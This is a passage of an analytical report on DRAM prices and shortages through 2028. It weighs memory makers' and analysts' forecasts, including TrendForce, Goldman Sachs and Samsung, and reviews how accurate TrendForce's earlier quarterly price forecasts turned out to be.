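Cloud companies have a strong motive to economize on memory. In August, TrendForce expected memory to take 68% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2027. If that is right, buying 10% less memory would save nearly 7% of their capital budgets. Even if the share is closer to half, few other savings would be as large.

Buyers have already committed to some purchases through supply agreements, which limits how much they can cut. A TrendForce analyst estimated in October that these agreements cover 60–70% of supply. Samsung is committing 60–70% of its capacity to multi-year deals with data center operators and AI companies, according to TweakTown's *Memory shortages will get only worse in 2027 and 2028, warns Samsung* (2026). SK hynix has contracted for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. Buyers can reduce orders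 for the remaining third to half without breaking an agreement, as Chinese cloud companies did in the fourth quarter.

As with NAND flash, buyers would cut orders for the uncommitted supply. If 65% of DRAM is under agreement and buyers want 5% less DRAM overall than planned, orders for the other 35% drop by about 14%.

Buyers can also draw down their inventories. If they cut them from twelve weeks' use to eight over a year, they purchase about 8% less than they use that year, even if they install as many servers as before. That 8% is several times the shortage Goldman expects in 2028. TrendForce's pessimistic scenario includes inventory cuts of this kind, which can happen quickly because nobody has to cancel a data center. Purchases recover once inventories reach the new level.

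Agreements with price ceilings make prices less volatile in both directions, but they don't prevent a fall in the average. Suppose 65% of DRAM sells at a ceiling of $100 and the rest at an open price of $130. If the open price drops to $100, the average falls 9.5%, from $110.50 to $100, while every agreement price stays the same. Once the open price is below $100, buyers with agreements are paying more than their competitors and will ask for new terms.

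Memory makers could refuse, but they rely on these few cloud companies for future sales, and the companies could buy less when the agreements expire. The outcome therefore depends largely on terms that are rarely published: whether the price follows the market, whether it has a floor, and what a buyer pays for taking less than the agreed volume. An agreement with a fixed price and a large prepayment would protect a maker's income well into a downturn.

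Buyers also take a risk by ordering less. In a shortage, makers can give an abandoned allocation to someone else, and a cloud company that needs the chips a quarter later may have to wait or pay more. TechInsights found in April that large buyers were committing to volumes years ahead rather than waiting for prices to correct. They evidently worried more about running out of memory than about overpaying. That worry fades as new factories open, which is one way expected supply can lower prices before the chips exist.

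### What the memory makers expect

On Samsung's earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, Jaejune Kim, an executive vice president in its memory business, thought it "unlikely to see any increase in incremental supply through 2028" and expected constraints to become "even more severe in 2027," according to TweakTown. In October the company again forecast a shortage through 2028, arguing that makers can't raise supply quickly because building factories and installing equipment takes too long.

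Kim probably meant that makers can't add supply beyond what they have already planned. Kim can hardly have meant that supply will stop growing, since Samsung plans to open P5 in 2027. The claim is plausible for 2027 but less certain for 2028, because SK hynix and Samsung have since brought factory openings forward or were already doing so, and process upgrades can raise output between openings.

SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expected 2027 to be the worst year for supply in the industry's history, 财联社 reported in July. In October the company said its output was in effect sold through 2029, but that includes volumes still under negotiation, which customers can decide not to buy. The signed share, more than half of capacity in 2027 and 2028, is more reliable, and it still shows that many customers expect to need large volumes in 2028.

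Both companies know things outsiders don't, including the terms of their agreements and what customers ask for each month. But they have to judge demand from orders and requests, which during a shortage include extra chips that customers may never buy.

### Can TrendForce and the memory makers both be right?

Most of what Samsung and SK hynix have said is about volumes, while TrendForce's forecast is about prices.

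| Statement | Subject | Could prices still fall in 2028? |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung: the shortage lasts through 2028 | Supply compared with demand | Yes, if the shortage shrinks |
| SK hynix: output is in effect sold through 2029 | Volumes | Yes, unless agreements fix the price |
| SK hynix: 2027 is the worst year ever for supply | Supply in 2027 | Yes; TrendForce also expects a shortage in 2027 |
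| Samsung: no increase in incremental supply through 2028 | Growth in supply | Less likely, if the statement is right |

Like Samsung, Goldman expects the DRAM shortage to continue in 2028. It puts the shortfall at 1.2% but forecasts that prices will fall by about a fifth, in line with TrendForce's base scenario.

This would be odd in an economics textbook, because a price normally rises while buyers want more than sellers have. But analysts measure demand by estimating how many servers, phones and PCs companies plan to build and how much memory each one needs, then compare the total with supply. Their estimate doesn't show how much buyers are willing to pay. A PC maker may plan to use more memory than it can get and still refuse to pay a higher price for it.

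During a shortage, buyers who expect the next quarter to be worse also raise prices by paying extra to secure chips now. Once they expect more supply, they can wait, and that extra payment disappears even if some orders remain unfilled. The price then depends more on whether the shortage is growing or shrinking than on whether it exists. Goldman's forecasts fit this pattern only loosely. Goldman expects the shortage to deepen in 2027, which it considers the tightest year in more than 15 years, but most of its 31–32% price increase comes from rises during 2026. If prices followed TrendForce's forecasts for 2026, Goldman's average for 2027 is only about 3–4% above the price at the end of 2026.

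Goldman forecasts that conventional DRAM prices will fall in 2028 despite a shortage, but will still be about four times as high as in the third quarter of 2025.

For 2028, TrendForce expects strong growth in bit supply and an easing shortage, while Samsung sees little room for extra supply. Morales's headline put the easing "years earlier" than memory makers claim, but TrendForce expects DRAM to be scarce throughout 2027 and Samsung expects it to be scarce through 2028, a difference of about one year. SK hynix's date of 2029 is how far ahead it has found buyers, and the shortage could end sooner.

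### Who gains from each forecast?

Memory makers benefit when customers expect a long shortage, because worried customers sign longer agreements at higher prices. TechInsights expects Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. If DRAM prices fell by 20% from TrendForce's 2027 level and makers sold the same number of bits, they would lose about $230 billion in annual revenue. Nearly all of that would come out of profit, since the chips would cost the same to make.

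Memory makers also have reasons not to exaggerate the shortage. Companies that mislead investors risk lawsuits, and a maker that trusts its own forecast too much could build more factories than it needs. Talk of an endless shortage also encourages competitors, especially CXMT, to expand.

Cloud companies and device makers benefit from expectations of lower prices because they can use a forecast of a 2028 decline to resist a long agreement at 2026 prices, or to ask for a clause that lets the price follow the market. They also supply some of the order plans that TrendForce collects. A buyer may report lower plans to weaken DRAM makers' bargaining position, or higher plans if it fears losing its allocation.

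Adata's chairman has suggested that the shortage could last a decade, according to TweakTown's report on the Samsung call. Adata makes memory modules, so it profits from the memory already in its warehouses when prices rise, and customers who expect prices to keep rising have a reason to buy now. A ten-year shortage would also require DRAM makers to keep underestimating demand long after they had time to build new factories, which makes this the least plausible of the published forecasts.

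TrendForce sells its research to both memory makers and buyers, so it has no obvious reason to favor either. But a striking forecast attracts attention, as the November coverage shows. Investment banks have clients who own or trade the makers' shares, which might give the banks a reason to be optimistic, but their recent revisions were downward. Goldman cut its SK hynix share price target from 3.5 million won to 2 million and its estimate of the company's 2028 earnings per share by 22%, though it still recommends the shares.

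Forecasts can also help cause the change they predict. If a server maker reads that DRAM will be cheaper in 2028, it may let its stocks run down late in 2027 instead of buying ahead. If many do this, prices fall sooner. The opposite happened in 2026, when warnings of a worse shortage gave buyers a reason to order early.

### How other forecasts compare

Forecasters have disagreed since early 2026 about when prices will start to fall. In the earliest of these forecasts, from March 2026, Counterpoint analyst Min-sung Hwang said there was "no scenario where memory prices correct in the second half," because large cloud companies still intended to buy. PC Gamer took this to mean the second half of 2027, but Hwang may well have meant the second half of 2026, which would agree with the rises TrendForce forecast for those quarters. Hwang also expected new production to make little difference before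 the second half of 2027, which fits the factory dates that Samsung and SK hynix later set.

Kyung expected relief in the second half of 2027, mainly from a surge in Chinese production. CXMT's share of world output is probably too small to provide that relief unless the other makers expand at the same time or Chinese buyers cut back. Sigmaintell, a consultancy in Beijing, also expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027, as Chiang (2026) reported in *Sigmaintell*. But it forecast that the memory market would keep growing through 2028 and might shrink in 2029. Prices may still fall in 2028 under that forecast, because makers' revenue can grow if they sell enough additional bits.

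By November, most of the new forecasts put the market's turn in 2027 or 2028. BNP Paribas analyst Karl Ackerman expected supply and demand to approach balance as early as mid-2027, about a year sooner than in his previous forecast. He cited new capacity, uncertain cloud spending in 2028 and weaker demand for PCs and phones. Ackerman cut his price target for Micron's shares from $1,700 to $775. The shares fell 11% on 24 November.

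| Date | Forecaster | When the market eases or turns |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Counterpoint | New production matters only from 2H27 |
| May 2026 | Kyung Kye-hyun | Shortage eases in 2H27 |
| Mid-2026 | Adata's chairman | Perhaps not for a decade |
| September 2026 | Sigmaintell | Gap narrows in 2027; market may shrink in 2029 |
| October 2026 | Samsung | Shortage lasts through 2028 |
| November 2026 | Counterpoint | Prices stabilize around mid-2027 |
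| November 2026 | BNP Paribas | Supply and demand near balance as early as mid-2027 |
| November 2026 | Goldman Sachs | Shortage shrinks and prices fall in 2028 |
| November 2026 | TrendForce | Prices fall from 1Q28, or from 4Q27 in the pessimistic scenario |

In July, four months before TrendForce's forecasts, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reported that a rally in memory shares had stalled as investors considered whether record spending on AI data centers could end in oversupply. A glut would go further than TrendForce's base scenario, in which the shortage eases. Earlier booms ended in gluts, and the capacity planned to open in 2029 would add to supply just after the first price falls that TrendForce expects.

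## How TrendForce's earlier forecasts turned out

TrendForce badly underestimated DRAM price rises at the start of the boom. Its first forecasts for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 were each almost 40 percentage points too low, and in September 2025 it still expected prices to fall in early 2026. Its forecasts for the next two quarters seem to have been much closer. But the 2028 forecast depends on predicting when prices will turn, which is harder than forecasting one quarter.

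### How TrendForce makes its forecasts

TrendForce estimates supply by surveying memory makers about their output, according to DRAMeXchange's *Market Intelligence*. It adds data on wafers started, chips per wafer, the share of chips that work, inventories and investment plans. For demand, it interviews device makers, their contract manufacturers, traders and distributors. It forecasts prices every month from its supply and demand estimates and past prices.

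The sufficiency ratio is the percentage by which supply, measured in bits, exceeds or falls short of demand. A small error in the estimate of either supply or demand can turn a forecast shortage into a surplus. Prices can also change by a much larger percentage than the ratio. By TrendForce's figures, prices more than doubled between the first and fourth quarters of 2026, although it put the year's shortage at only 1–2%.

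Contract prices are confidential, so for DRAM TrendForce mainly asks PC makers what they paid and memory makers what they charged, then publishes only the highest, lowest and average price, according to DRAMeXchange's *Price Information Center*. It has better access to spot prices because DRAMeXchange runs its own trading department, though this means the company trades in a market whose prices it publishes. The average for conventional DRAM combines memory for PCs, servers, phones, graphics cards and consumer electronics. TrendForce discusses all five in its July release but does not give their weights.

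Subscribers can see the sufficiency ratios, the supply and demand model, monthly price forecasts and estimates of each factory's output, according to DRAMeXchange's *Membership*. The web page for TrendForce's 12-page report *2026 Memory Price Forecast* (2025) lists a price of $23,000, apparently for a membership that includes the report. Subscribers also get forecasts earlier. TrendForce dated its paid forecast for the second quarter of 2026 five days before the press release.

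### Forecasts for the next quarter

The table shows TrendForce's public forecasts of the quarterly rise in conventional DRAM contract prices. Each miss is the difference between the midpoint of the first forecast and the midpoint of the outcome.

| Quarter | First forecast | Later forecasts | Outcome | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4Q25 | 8–13% (24 September) | 18–23% (29 October), 45–50% (late November) | 45–50% | 37 points too low |
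| 1Q26 | 55–60% (5 January) | 90–95% (2 February) | 93–98% | 38 points too low |
| 2Q26 | 58–63% (31 March) | Same on 1 June | No percentage given | Probably small |
| 3Q26 | 13–18% (3 July) | Same on 2 October | No percentage given | Probably small |
| 4Q26 | 10–15% (by 2 October) | Same on 1 December | Quarter not over | Not yet known |

The first forecast for late 2025 comes from TrendForce's *DRAM Prices to Continue Rising in 4Q25, Server Demand Surges Ahead* (2025). TrendForce announced the October revision in a press release, and SemiMedia's *Q4 DRAM pricing outlook* (2025) reported the November one. In February TrendForce reported that prices had risen by 45–50%, or by 50–55% with HBM included. (Its January figure of 53–58% was probably an early estimate that also included HBM.)

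TrendForce published its initial forecast for the first quarter of 2026 in *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026). It raised that forecast by 35 points four weeks later and reported the outcome in *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026).

A PC maker that used the midpoint of the September forecast to budget $110.5 million for DRAM in the fourth quarter of 2025 would have needed $147.5 million to buy the same chips, or 33% more. In the first quarter of 2026, prices ended up 24% higher than the January forecast implied.

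TrendForce's ranges are a poor guide to how uncertain its forecasts are. Each range is five points wide, but the outcomes for those two quarters were more than 30 points above the top of the first range. TrendForce also reports outcomes as five-point ranges, so the width probably reflects rounding or differences between buyers. The 0–5% forecast for each quarter of the second half of 2027 is better read as a central estimate with much more uncertainty than its width suggests.

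The later forecasts were much more accurate, partly because buyers and makers had settled more of the prices by then. Negotiations can last well into a quarter. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026), published in mid-May, reported that Samsung was seeking one sharp increase and SK hynix a series of milder ones. TrendForce did not expect final prices until late that month. It also reported that talks for the third quarter slipped into August. The November 2025 forecast matched the outcome exactly, but more than half of the quarter was already over.

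For the second quarter of 2026, TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* gives revenue but no percentage for the price rise. The same is true of the third quarter in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Revenue can still show whether the forecasts were far off:

- **4Q25 and 1Q26:** revenue rose from $41.4 billion to $97 billion, or 134%. The first price forecasts compound to a rise of 74%, so shipments would have had to grow by 35% to produce that revenue. That was impossible in a shortage.
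- **2Q26 and 3Q26:** revenue rose from $97 billion to $192.6 billion, or 99%. The price forecasts compound to 85%, so shipments would have had to grow by only about 7%.

TrendForce described shipment growth in the second quarter as modest and expected the same in the third, so total growth of 7% over the two quarters is plausible. HBM prices rose more slowly than other memory prices, so conventional prices may have risen somewhat more than TrendForce forecast, but there is no sign of another very large error.

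TrendForce also seems to have been closer than the memory makers' own signals. In July, *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (Li, 2026) reported that suppliers were signaling increases of around 30% for the third quarter. If all DRAM prices had risen that much, shipments would have had to fall by 4% for revenue to grow by 24.5%. Makers have a reason to open negotiations with a high number, and TrendForce evidently discounted the 30% figure.

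Long-term agreements have made prices easier to forecast. Price ceilings now cover nearly half of purchases, according to Evertiq. If prices for that half stay at their ceilings, a 20-point error in forecasting the other half adds about 10 points of error to the average. But forecasts can still miss when makers raise prices early. In July, TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) reported that several makers had already built expected increases into their second-quarter prices. One quarter can then come in above its forecast and the next below it, so it is fairer to judge neighboring quarters together.

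### The price fall that TrendForce expected in early 2026

On 10 September 2025, TrendForce still expected DRAM prices to fall in the first half of 2026, though by less than it had previously thought. It was preparing to raise its estimates of server demand because of AI. By 3 October it was forecasting a "structural" price increase in 2026, as makers moved capacity to servers and left other buyers short.

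The public summary of the September bulletin does not give the size of the fall TrendForce expected. If prices had risen by 10.5% in the fourth quarter of 2025, as TrendForce then forecast, and fallen by, say, 5% in each of the next two quarters, DRAM would have cost about the same in the second quarter of 2026 as in the third quarter of 2025. It actually cost about 4.6 times as much, if the second-quarter rise matched TrendForce's later forecast.

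Much of the error came from underestimating demand. At the end of October, after reversing its view, TrendForce still expected server shipments to grow by about 4% in 2026. By July 2026 it had raised that forecast to 17%. If servers use about half of all DRAM, the 13 extra points add roughly 6% to total demand, several times the shortage that TrendForce estimated for the year.

Better surveys might not have prevented this, because buyers had not yet decided to place some of the orders. Cloud companies increased their server memory stocks and drew up new purchasing plans for 2026 and 2027 as the shortage developed.

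The October forecast was still useful because TrendForce correctly predicted, three months before 2026 began, that DRAM prices would rise. Its number for the current quarter was far too low, and it did not foresee the size of the increase, but a company that bought DRAM ahead after reading the forecast would have avoided most of the rise.

### HBM prices in 2026

TrendForce also revised its forecast for HBM prices. In August 2025 it expected competition among makers for orders to push down HBM3e prices in 2026, according to its *HBM Market Bulletin* (2025), but it thought more expensive HBM4 would keep the average HBM price stable. In October it forecast that HBM contract prices would fall year over year, because makers were competing harder and buyers had healthy inventories.

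By December the shortage of conventional DRAM had changed that reasoning. Nvidia had opened talks on 2026 supplies in May 2025, when buyers had more bargaining power, and had obtained low initial prices. Conventional DRAM then became so profitable that makers could threaten to move capacity away from HBM, and the makers reopened some of those deals. On 16 December TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2025) reported that the expected fall in HBM3e prices had "significantly narrowed." Two days later, TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025) forecast a slight increase in those prices.

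HBM prices did fall, at least at first. TrendForce found that declining HBM contract prices held back SK hynix's average price in the first quarter of 2026, and GamesBeat reported Counterpoint's finding that HBM was cheaper in the second quarter than a year earlier. In August, TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* still forecast that the average price would dip in 2026 before surging in 2027.

The October forecast was therefore closer for HBM overall. The December forecast covered only HBM3e, whose contract prices were rising by June, according to TrendForce's *2Q26 HBM Market Dynamics and Forecast* (2026). But HBM4 costs more than HBM3e, so its arrival should have raised the average HBM price. If that average fell, HBM3e's average price for the year probably fell too.

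TrendForce was right in December that scarce conventional DRAM would eventually make HBM more expensive, but it expected this too early. HBM contracts are annual, so most of the increase could not come until 2027, as TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) explained in June. A forecast of lower DRAM prices in 2028 could also prove too early if long-term agreements delay the effect of new supply.

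### Other forecasters were also too low

Like TrendForce, other forecasters underestimated the boom. In April 2026 TechInsights found that first-quarter prices had exceeded even its highest scenario, the AI Stretch Case.

Stock analysts were further off than TrendForce. In late January, S&P Global (2026) published analysts' average estimates of how much each maker's conventional DRAM prices would rise in 2026 as a whole: 116% for Samsung, 78% for SK hynix and 54% for Micron. Contract prices nearly doubled in the first quarter alone. On TrendForce's figures, the 2026 average will be about 3.2 times the price in the fourth quarter of 2025, the most expensive quarter of that year. Makers' average prices can lag behind contract prices, but not by enough to explain the gap.

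Even in June 2026, research firms were still raising their forecasts for the coming quarters, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Jun. 2026* (2026).

Forecasters tend to make the same mistakes because they talk to the same makers and buyers and read one another's work. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. This applies to the forecast most of them now share, that the market will turn in 2027 or 2028.

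### Earlier downturns

DRAM prices began to slump in 2018 and 2022, and fell more briefly around the end of 2024. In a November 2024 release carried by TechPowerUp, TrendForce reported that contract prices had risen by 8–13% in the third quarter and forecast that they would fall in the fourth. TrendForce was right that the market was weakening, as falling contract prices helped reduce DRAM revenue in early 2025. But it published this forecast when the fourth quarter was already about half over. Less than a year after that decline, prices were rising by almost half in a single quarter.

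Spot prices can be misleading, as they were during the slump that began in 2018. In July 2019 they jumped by 24% on average, while the contract price of a common 8-gigabyte DDR4 module fell by 10.5%, from $28.50 to $25.50, according to TrendForce's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways* (2019). The rally did not mean the slump was over, because makers had large inventories that the spot market was too small to absorb. In November 2026 the two prices were again moving in opposite directions, but with spot prices falling and contract prices rising.

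The next slump ended abruptly. Once buyers believed in 2023 that prices had bottomed out, they started ordering again, and DRAM revenue rose by 18% in one quarter to $13.48 billion, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry's Revenue Rose by Nearly 20% QoQ for 3Q23* (2023). A downturn can be just as abrupt if buyers hold back near a peak.

The 2019 and 2023 releases describe slumps that were already under way or ending, and the 2024 forecast looked only weeks ahead, so none of them tests whether TrendForce can predict a slump a year ahead.

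### What this record implies for 2028

TrendForce's forecasts were far too low in late 2025 and early 2026, but its next miss could be in either direction. Both errors came from the same unexpected surge in demand, so they are closer to one mistake than two independent ones. Forecasters who underestimate changes will be too low when prices accelerate and too high when prices turn down. The latter may already have happened with NAND flash, since TrendForce has had to lower its forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026.

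TrendForce's revisions for conventional DRAM also tended to go in the same direction. It raised its forecast for late 2025 twice, and in October it saw "a strong likelihood of further upward revision" to a forecast that it then more than doubled. If it reacts as slowly to bad news, it could cut its revenue forecasts again after lowering them in November 2026. But this pattern isn't reliable, because the last revision to its HBM forecasts moved them further from the outcome.

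Price ceilings also limit how far average prices can rise above a forecast, but they don't stop prices from falling below it. A sudden drop in demand could therefore cause a larger forecast error than an equally sudden increase, unless the agreements also have price floors.

The possible errors in TrendForce's forecasts are large compared with the price changes it now predicts. The midpoints of its ranges imply a 19% rise in conventional DRAM prices over all of 2027. In each of the two quarters it misjudged most, the actual price was 24–33% above the level implied by its first forecast.

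TrendForce does have one advantage it lacked in 2025. New factories take years to build, so it already knows roughly which ones can add supply in 2028. Demand is harder to predict, and was TrendForce's biggest error for 2026. Goldman Sachs expects DRAM demand to grow by 17% in 2028. If growth were 6 percentage points higher, about the effect of TrendForce's error on server shipments in 2026, demand would grow by 23%, slightly faster than supply, and the shortage would not shrink. If growth were 6 points lower, makers would have about 4% more DRAM than buyers wanted, and prices could fall much faster than Goldman forecasts.
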